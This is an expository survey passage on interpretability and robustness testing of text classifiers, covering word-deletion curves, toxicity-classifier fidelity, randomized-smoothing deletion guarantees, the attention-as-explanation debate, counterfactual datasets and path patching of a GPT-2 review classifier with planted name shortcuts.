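Whether deleting words is harmless depends on the task, even when the words look unimportant. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "an", "of" and "the") from texts. One of their datasets, TREC-6, sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

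| Dataset | Tokens removed | Full texts | Cleaned for testing only | Cleaned for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 questions | 55% | 96.9% | 48.8% | 85.6% |
| SST-2 reviews | 46% | 90.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| BBC News | 45% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 39% | 68.1% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

BERT lost about half its accuracy on the questions but only 4 to 9 points on the other datasets. This is probably because common lists of stop words include "who", "where" and "how", which often determine the type of a question.

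Miyajiwala and colleagues treat the removed tokens as unwanted and the loss of accuracy as a weakness of the model. The last column suggests that they are mostly right, even for TREC-6. A BERT model trained on cleaned questions reached 85.6%, so the remaining words are usually enough to identify the question's type. Of the 48 points lost, about 11 seem to reflect missing information, and the other 37 arose because the model had never learned to classify questions in this form. Only those 37 count against its robustness. On SST-2, though, missing information accounts for about 7 of the 9 points lost.

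A flat curve can also be a sign that a classifier reacts too little to missing text, as with the question-answering models that stayed confident on meaningless remnants. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* describes neural networks as over-sensitive to small changes and under-sensitive to the deletion of large parts of a text. It proposes requiring that a model's confidence never rise as words are deleted, and proving for individual texts that the model meets this requirement. The proof succeeded for 2.8% of the SNLI test examples with ordinary training and 18.4% with training designed for the purpose.

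This requirement is too strict for many reviews. Deleting "dull" from the example removes evidence against "positive", so confidence should rise.

For question answering, the right response to a missing passage is easier to define. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) describes transformers trained to answer "unknown" when the text that determined the answer was removed. After this training, they did so more than 90% of the time and still performed about as well on the complete texts as models with ordinary training. A model therefore doesn't have to ignore decisive deletions to be accurate.

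### Other edits and the worst case

If a classifier stays accurate when words are deleted, that is weak evidence that it will stay accurate under other edits. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether they mean the same thing, Neerudu and colleagues compared dropping the nouns with giving each character a 10% chance of being replaced. The table shows the share of each model's original accuracy that remained after each edit.

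| Model | Without nouns | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| T5 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The three models look equally robust when nouns are removed, but random typing errors affect them very differently. BERT may do badly because the errors make matching words in the two sentences look different. Its high score without nouns isn't clearly a good sign, because removing nouns can change the right answer. For example, "The firm hired a lawyer" and "The firm hired a chef" become identical without their nouns.

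Even among deletions, a curve covers only one of the 15,504 ways to delete five words from a 20-word sentence. The search by Hase and colleagues showed that a curve can miss deletions that lower confidence far more.

A classifier is robust to deletion only if its prediction stays the same under the worst deletion, not just a typical one. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinary classifiers with input reduction, removing words until the prediction was wrong. This lowered accuracy by 51.78% on average. Input reduction removes the words that are supposed to matter least, so a curve averaged over many texts might stay flat through many deletions while individual predictions fail.

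Some of those failures may not count, because the deletions may have changed the text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a sentence encoder to keep only altered texts that were similar to the originals. They then prompted a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether the meaning was still similar, and the output was "yes" for 73% to 78% of the deletions that caused failures, depending on the dataset. This check is rough, but even if the remaining quarter or so did change the meaning, most of the failures still count.

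### Toxic comments that stay flat

Crothers and colleagues report the clearest case of a flat curve that might be a good sign. They tested eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets: SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments (Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments). As in their film-review example, they ranked the tokens by integrated gradients and masked them until the predicted class changed.

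The table gives the results in percent. Macro F1 measures performance on the unaltered texts and gives each class equal weight, however rare. A high fidelity (1 minus the average flip point) means that the predicted class changes early.

| Dataset | Model | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Class never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
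| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but masking never changes BERT's prediction for 9% of the comments and RoBERTa's for 86%. Researchers who use fidelity to measure explainability would prefer BERT.

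Crothers and colleagues argue that this is backwards. In the data they used, 90.84% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic. Removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it offensive, so a good classifier should keep calling it acceptable until no words are left. (Deleting "not" from "you are not an idiot" is an exception.) If the label changes to "toxic" before then, the classifier has made a mistake, which shows up as a steep curve.

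For a toxic comment, by contrast, masking the insult should change the label, so a flat curve would indicate a fault. An average over both kinds of comment therefore can't show which model behaves better.

The paper doesn't split its results by class, but they are consistent with each model tending to give heavily masked text one particular label. About 9% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, and BERT's prediction never changed for 9% of the comments. If BERT tends to label heavily masked text as toxic, the toxic comments would keep their label to the end and nearly all the others would lose theirs. If RoBERTa tends to label such text as acceptable, the comments that change label would be mostly toxic ones. RoBERTa's prediction changed for 14% of the comments, and early, after an average of about 16% of the tokens were masked. This is roughly what would happen if most of those comments were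 toxic and had just lost their insults.

If this explanation is right, RoBERTa's flat curves mostly reflect correct behaviour. But RoBERTa might also label a comment as acceptable whenever it contains a few unknown tokens, even if the insult is still there, which would be a serious weakness that the curves would not reveal. To rule this out, someone would have to mask harmless words in toxic comments and check that the label stays "toxic".

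RoBERTa's curve is much flatter than BERT's on Wikipedia, but not on every dataset. On Civil Comments, BERT's predicted class never changed for 88% of the comments as tokens were removed, so the gap on Wikipedia is not a general difference between the two kinds of encoder.

A classifier that labelled every Wikipedia comment acceptable would be right 90.84% of the time, and removing tokens would never change its predictions. Its macro F1 would be only about 48%, because it would score zero on the toxic class. Reporting macro F1 next to the curve therefore exposes a classifier that is robust only because it ignores its input, while reporting accuracy would not.

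Crothers and colleagues also point out that masking can itself be an adversarial attack, which is a small change to a text that makes a classifier mislabel it although the true label stays the same. In one AG News item about a recall vote in Venezuela, masking the word "vote" changed BERT's prediction from world news to business, although the item is still plainly world news without that word. Replacing "vote" with a near-synonym had the same effect.

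### Attacked texts and adversarial training

The same researchers measured fidelity on texts successfully altered by four published attacks that change words or characters. Fidelity was higher than on unaltered texts in 29 of the 32 combinations of classifier and attack. On the Wikipedia comments, it rose from 30.4% to 70–80% for BERT and from 11.8% to 42–54% for RoBERTa.

Most attacks try to change as few words as possible, so the resulting wrong prediction depends heavily on the changed words. Integrated gradients rank these words near the top, so they are masked early, and the classifier often flips back to its original, correct answer. The three exceptions all involved the RoBERTa model for climate tweets, which had the highest fidelity on unaltered texts. Crothers and colleagues suggest that this model already relied on a few words, and that the attacks disrupted those words and spread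 the importance more evenly.

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data to make a classifier more robust. An earlier, smaller experiment suggested that it also raises scores like fidelity. To check this, Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models, one for each combination of encoder, dataset and attack, on equal numbers of original and attacked texts. The table shows fidelity on unaltered texts, with the range across the four attacks used in training.

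| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |

They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on sensitivity to masking, which is true across datasets, but the results within each dataset follow a pattern. Fidelity changed by less than 4 points for every model on SST-2 and the climate tweets, and rose by at least 10 points for all 16 models trained on toxic comments. Perhaps the new training data changed which class those 16 models assign to heavily masked text.

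Results varied much more on attacked texts. For BERT on Civil Comments, fidelity after training ranged from 8.9% to 80.7%, depending on the attack.

If adversarial training did make the toxicity classifiers more robust, the more robust models had steeper curves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a flat curve showed robustness. This remains a guess without figures for how well the 32 models resist new attacks, but the results don't support judging robustness from a curve.

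### A guarantee against deletion

It is possible to prove that no deletion of up to a certain number of words will change a prediction. The method is called randomized smoothing, and the version based on deleting words comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which applied it to malware detection. Huang and colleagues adapted it to text with any number of classes. It works as follows:

1. Make a large number of copies of the text, and delete each word of each copy with probability p, for example 0.9.
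2. Run a classifier on every thinned copy. This classifier has had fine-tuning on thinned texts, so it can handle them.
3. Count the votes. The class with the most votes is the prediction.
4. Use the winner's lead over the runner-up to calculate how many deletions the prediction is sure to survive.

The calculation for deletions is short. Suppose somebody deletes r words from the text. Among the thinned copies of the original, a share pʳ happen to have lost all r of those words. These copies are exactly like thinned copies of the shortened text, so they show how the vote on the shortened text would go. The remaining copies make up a share of 1 − pʳ, and at most they can add 1 − pʳ to the winner's lead. If the lead m is larger than that, the winner must also be ahead among the copies that count:

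m > 1 − pʳ, or equivalently r < log(1 − m) / log p

If the deletion rate is 0.9 and a review gets 85% of the votes for "positive" and 10% for "negative", the lead is 0.75. For 13 deletions, 1 − 0.9¹³ is 0.746, just below the lead, and for 14 deletions the value is 0.771, just above it. So deleting 13 or fewer words cannot change the prediction, whichever words they are.

The guarantee can also cover insertions and substitutions, although the method only deletes words. A substituted word has no effect on copies from which it has been deleted. The condition is stricter, m > 2(1 − pʳ), because the altered text can produce new copies that vote for the runner-up. With the same lead of 0.75, the prediction is safe against any four edits.

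In practice the vote shares are estimates. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to calculate the guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the vote and the median number of edits of any kind that the guarantee covers. The base classifier, RoBERTa, reached 93.5% accuracy by itself on IMDb and 98.0% on a dataset of spam emails.

| Deletion rate | IMDb accuracy | IMDb edits | Spam accuracy | Spam edits |
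|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.3% | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

Deleting more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the classifier fewer words to judge from. Spam is easy to recognise from a tenth of its words, so accuracy falls only a little. Film reviews are harder to classify, and at a deletion rate of 90% the guarantee covers only two edits to the median review. By the formulas above, that corresponds to between four and seven deletions.

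The guarantee covers all of the about 116 million ways to delete four words from a review of average length (231 words). This makes it stronger than it may seem next to a confidence-drop curve, which might stay flat through a hundred deletions.

The guarantee covers only the voting procedure, so an auditor can't use it to show that a company's existing classifier is robust unless the company adopts that procedure.

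Voting also helps against attacks that the guarantee doesn't cover. In tests on 1,000 IMDb reviews, two word-substitution attacks cut the ordinary RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 9.2% and 8.0%, while the vote's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 55.3% and 54.0%. Robustness to deletion can therefore extend to other edits, at least when the classifier was trained on texts with random deletions and the prediction combines its votes on many such texts.

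None of this means that the prediction should stay the same. Huang and colleagues note that a few edits can change the meaning of a text, especially in sentiment analysis, where a single adjective may determine the sentiment. Suppose the vote labels "the film is not bad" as positive, with a guarantee that deleting any one word won't change the label. It must then also label "the film is bad" as positive, which is wrong. The guarantee is more useful for fake news, because detecting it typically depends on features spread across the article.

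Zhang and colleagues offer separate guarantees for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. For deletion, their method randomly replaces words with padding and shuffles the order. With BERT, they report certified accuracies of 94.6% on AG News, 93.8% on Amazon reviews and 91.4% on IMDb. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee. The reported figures don't include the number of deletions the guarantee covers, and certified accuracy declines as that number grows.

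Huang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the *Text-CRS* guarantee doesn't cover the deletion of even one arbitrary word. The guarantee limits how far words can move in total, and deleting a word moves every word after it. If a 20-word text fills the classifier's input, deleting the first word moves the other 19 words up by one place each and sends the padding that replaces it 19 places to the end. The total is 38, but the guarantee can never cover more than 20, the length of the input. The total also exceeds the limit when a text fills a longer input. The objection is sound for texts that fill the input, but *Text-CRS* pads shorter texts to a fixed length, and a text well under half that length might still have a guarantee against one deletion.

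A later method improves on the fixed deletion rate. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share of the words from longer texts, since these can usually lose more without becoming unrecognisable. In the simplest version, the rate for a text of n words is

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k a constant. Long texts therefore keep about k words on average, whatever their length. With k = 23, a review of 231 words would lose 90% of its words and one of 1,000 words would lose 97.7%. On four datasets, including IMDb and the spam emails, adapting the rate to the length increased the average number of edits covered by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most 2 points compared with earlier methods.

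## Whether a curve shows how the model reasons

Researchers also read removal tests as evidence of how a classifier reasons. Deleting "superb" from "a dull plot but superb acting" lowered the confidence in "positive" from 0.90 to 0.22, and it is tempting to conclude that the classifier gave the film credit for its acting, as a reader would. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Dependence: the classifier would be much less confident without "superb".
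- Mechanism: the classifier uses "superb" in a particular way, for example as praise of the acting that outweighs the criticism of the plot.
- Human-like reasoning: the classifier gets from the words to the answer as a person would.

Deletion directly supports only the claim about dependence. Reaching the other two takes extra premises, and the full argument would go something like this:

1. Deleting "superb" lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.22.
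2. The fall comes from losing the word, not from the oddness of the shortened text.
3. So the prediction depends on "superb".
4. Only a classifier that treats "superb" as praise of the acting would depend on it in this way.
5. So the classifier treats "superb" as praise of the acting.
6. People rely on "superb" too, and a classifier that relies on the same words as people reasons from them in the same way.
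7. So the classifier reasons about this review as a person would.

The argument is reasonable through step 3, since removing one word rarely makes a text a very unusual input for a fine-tuned encoder. Step 4 is false because classifiers that work quite differently can depend on "superb" to exactly the same degree. Step 6 fails for a similar reason, because two readers can rely on the same word but use it differently.

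Deleting tokens is better at ruling out human-like reasoning than at supporting it. For example, Feng and colleagues' question-answering model was just as confident without the word "Broncos" in a question about the Super Bowl, so it evidently did not process the question as a person does.

### What deletion never tests

Deletion shortens a text but never rearranges it. The review has six different words, so there are 64 versions of it with some, all or none of the words deleted, and the remaining words are in their original order in every one. A classifier that ignores word order could therefore give the same confidence as one that uses it on all 64 versions. Here are two such classifiers, with invented numbers:

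| Text | Ignores word order | Uses word order |
|---|---|---|
| a dull plot but superb acting | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a dull plot but acting | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| a superb plot but dull acting | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Both classifiers depend equally on "superb". Their confidence-drop curves are identical for any removal order, and so are their Shapley values, which are computed from the same 64 versions. But the classifier that ignores word order can't be treating "superb" as praise of the acting in particular, because it makes the same prediction when the word describes the plot.

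One rearranged sentence is enough to tell these two classifiers apart. No text can do so if two classifiers agree on every possible input.

### Two networks with the same scores

The product x₁x₂x₃, which You and colleagues used to criticise relevance propagation, is the simplest example of two networks that agree on everything. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the calculations are:

| | Network A: (x₁x₂)x₃ | Network B: x₁(x₂x₃) |
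|---|---|---|
| intermediate value | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| output | 6 × 4 = 24 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| leave-one-out scores | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| relevance after the first split | 12 for x₁x₂, 12 for x₃ | 12 for x₁, 12 for x₂x₃ |
| final relevance scores | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |

Relevance propagation works backwards through the multiplications and halves the relevance at each one, so the input that is multiplied in last gets the largest share. Longer removal tests don't help to distinguish the networks, because setting any input to zero makes the whole product zero. Both curves therefore drop to zero at the first step and stay there.

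You et al. count this in favour of leave-one-out, citing implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. The principle is right for a measure of dependence, because someone who wants to know whether removing a certain word would have changed a decision has no reason to care about the order of the multiplications.

The same property limits leave-one-out as a measure of mechanism, because it can't detect that the networks take different steps. A developer who plans to alter part of a network needs to know what that part computes, and two networks with the same scores may respond differently to the change.

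Relevance propagation responds to the difference, but this doesn't make it an accurate account of the mechanism. The equal split is a rule its designers chose, and nothing in either network corresponds to x₃ being twice as important as x₁. You et al. also found that the choice of grouping affected relevance scores in small attention networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They omitted the softmax from these networks because the matrices in ordinary attention can't be regrouped as freely.

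Step 4 would be justified by what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it among three assumptions behind existing tests of explanations, without defending it. The two product networks are a counterexample if the order of multiplication is part of a reasoning process. A coarser definition of "reasoning" could avoid the counterexample, but if the word covers only what a model outputs for each input, the claim about mechanism adds nothing to the claim about dependence.

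Removal tests also rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Words that overlap in meaning, such as "touching" and "moving", violate it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two can be dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't match how the model reached that prediction.

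They also warn against using people's judgement to measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. Evidence that an explanation helps its users doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this kind of usefulness utility and treats it as separate from faithfulness.

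Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausibility and faithfulness are correlated. They measured how much the top-ranked fifth of the tokens in e-SNLI texts overlapped with the words crowd workers had marked, then compared this overlap with the ranking's win rate against random tokens. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value and far from statistically significant.

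With about 400 texts per model, the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would explain only 2% of the variation, so agreement with people would still be a poor guide to what these models rely on. The result covers only one dataset, and the relationship could be stronger in a task such as sentiment classification, where a few obvious words often determine the answer.

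Even a strong correlation would show only that people and the model pick out the same words, as both invented classifiers do with "superb". It would not establish that the model reasons like a person.

### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019 researchers used removal to test whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Many recurrent networks then had a single attention layer that gave each word a weight, and papers often presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for a prediction.

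In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.3 for SST sentences and 0.34 for IMDb reviews. Across all the classification datasets, it ranged from 0.06 for one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 for one class of hospital records, and on one question-answering task it was −0.01. Leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients than with attention.

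Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of each network fixed and searched for different attention weights that left the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but moving the emphasis to "was" gave essentially the same prediction. They concluded that it is misleading to present the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim by removing items inside the network. They set attention weights to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence left the class unchanged for 86% to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing items in order of gradient often changed the class sooner than removing them in order of attention.

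Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, produces a combination that no training would yield. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

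To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to match the original outputs while attending to different words. This was possible, though the alternative weights were usually less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
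|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simpler classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter for the task. On every dataset but Anemia, the alternative weights did much worse than the original ones, and on SST and IMDb they did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some of the datasets they considered, a network with fixed, equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention. On AG News, for instance, it scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so that dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

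Much of this dispute arises because people are making different claims. An attention weight is part of the mechanism, since it determines how much of a word's vector goes into the mixture. A leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction depends on the word. A word can have a large weight and a score near zero if another word provides the same information, so the weak correlations show that attention is a poor guide to dependence, not that it plays no part in the prediction. The fact that the weights help a second classifier doesn't show which words the first one needed.

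Context also weakens the link between an attention weight and a word. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" already contains information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace found that correlations between attention weights and leave-one-out results were about 0.375 higher on average in networks that didn't mix in context. Serrano and Smith found that attention did about as well as gradients, or better, in such networks.

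None of these experiments used transformers, which have many attention layers. When Basu and Chakraborty tested attention rankings on transformers, the results depended on the removal operator. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention in a language model told not to use a certain word. The forbidden word received almost the same average attention when the model used it anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012). The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

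### The same labels from different words

The two classifiers in each of Zafar and colleagues' pairs gave most texts the same label but often ranked different tokens highest, so the pairs seem at first to be real counterparts to the two product networks. Zafar and colleagues describe the paired classifiers as almost functionally equivalent.

The comparison is not quite valid, because these classifiers agree on complete texts but may disagree on shortened ones. Exact SHAP scores depend only on a classifier's outputs for versions of the text with tokens missing. If two classifiers gave the same confidence for every such version, their exact scores would be identical, even if their internal steps were different. So when SHAP scores differ, either the classifiers' outputs differ somewhere or the scores contain sampling error. Running SHAP twice on the same classifier would show how much of the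 difference is due to sampling.

Suppose one classifier labels "a touching and moving film" positive because of "touching", and another because of "moving". Both label the full review correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish them, but deleting "touching" can. Removing words is therefore more informative than comparing labels, although it doesn't show how either classifier processes the word it relies on.

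Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose last layers had random weights. The table shows how much the top quarter of tokens overlapped, averaged over four encoders and four datasets.

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, length of the vector | 68% | 69% |
| integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
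| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

By the gradient measure, a trained classifier was as similar to its randomised copy as to another trained classifier, probably because the copy has the same encoder and the gradients mostly reflect the encoder. SHAP, which uses only outputs, separated the trained classifiers from the randomised copies much better. A method with access to the weights is therefore not necessarily more informative about what a classifier has learned than one that removes tokens.

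### Changing the meaning

Swapping "dull" and "superb" in the review distinguished the two invented classifiers because it changed the sentence's meaning without changing which words it contained. Researchers can build datasets of such pairs, in which the two texts differ in a known aspect of meaning.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate the pairs automatically for three tasks: detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. The procedure has four steps:

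1. Specify which concepts influence which others, as a set of equations with random noise.
2. Draw a value for each concept, and have a language model write a text that expresses these values, using a given template and the persona of an author.
3. Change one concept, such as a job candidate's race, and recalculate any concepts that depend on it. Keep the noise, the template and the persona the same.
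4. Have the language model write the text again with the new values.

If x is the original text and x̃ the new one, the effect of the change on a classifier is

effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

where f here gives the probabilities of all the classes. Toker and colleagues use these effects as the standard for judging explanations. Besides the size of the error, they measure how often an explanation puts two changes in the right order.

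This differs from token removal in two ways. A concept can appear in many words at once, or only by implication, so deleting one word may leave many other clues to it. The new text also expresses a different value of the concept, whereas deletion only removes words. The measured effects can differ from what the training data would lead us to expect. Fine-tuned classifiers tracked the effects built into the data, but GPT-4o and some other language models responded very little to demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues suggest that later training intended to reduce bias is the reason.

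The pairs don't always isolate one aspect of meaning, because changing a concept also changes the concepts that depend on it. The texts are synthetic, so the effects could differ on real CVs. Since the effect is a difference between outputs, it has the same limitation as leave-one-out. It can show that a classifier responds to a concept but not what steps the classifier uses, because two networks that compute the same function by different steps will always have the same effects.

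### Intervening inside the classifier

The two product networks are easy to tell apart by their intermediate values. If x₃ changes from 4 to 5, both outputs rise to 30, but the intermediate value stays at 6 in network A and rises from 12 to 15 in network B.

In a transformer, researchers can go further and replace intermediate values to find out which ones affect the output. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with their GPT-2 classifier of film reviews, in which planted actors' names had become shortcuts to the label. They used a method called path patching:

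1. Run the classifier on a positive review that contains the name planted in negative reviews.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the activations, which are the outputs of each component.
3. Run the first version again, but replace one component's activations with the stored ones, and measure how much the gap between the two labels' logits changes.

A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the label, and one of them mattered most. The researchers traced the input to these heads mainly to the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each token separately. They propose that the early layers retrieve information associated with the name, and the late heads copy it to the final token, where it shifts the prediction towards one label.

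To check this account, they ran the classifier on reviews with random names, but replaced the activations along this route with those the planted name had produced. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in this test.

| Reviews | Random name | Planted name | Random name, activations from planted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

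The inserted activations reproduced 56% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. The name therefore does affect the classifier's output through this route, but a substantial part of the effect goes through other parts of the network.

Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. Misleading names still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 points on positive reviews.

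LIME, which removes words, was about as good at distinguishing planted names from random ones, so token removal was enough to find the shortcut. But it could not have shown which heads carried the shortcut or that switching them off would mostly disable it.

The two kinds of evidence can also disagree. One negative review ended with the rating "4/10", and the method that Eshuijs and colleagues built on these attention heads gave its highest score to "10", while LIME gave the rating little importance. Both could be right. The review also called an actor "talentless", so the classifier may have used the rating without needing it. But the high score may have had little to do with the rating, because "10" was the last token of the review, and Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a late token can accumulate information from everything before it.

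Eshuijs and colleagues describe the classifier as deciding before it has processed the whole text, which is true in a limited sense. In a decoder, the vector at a name's position can't contain information from later words, so any label information there doesn't depend on the rest of the review. But the heads that use it are in the last layers and can also use information from every other position.

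The findings come from one small model and one kind of shortcut. Internal interventions are also complicated by the fact that later heads can compensate for heads a researcher switches off. When the planted names were rarer in the training data, the effect seemed to involve more components. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that a model dedicates specific components to a frequent shortcut. But the rarest names hardly affected accuracy, so path patching had little effect to trace in the models trained on them.
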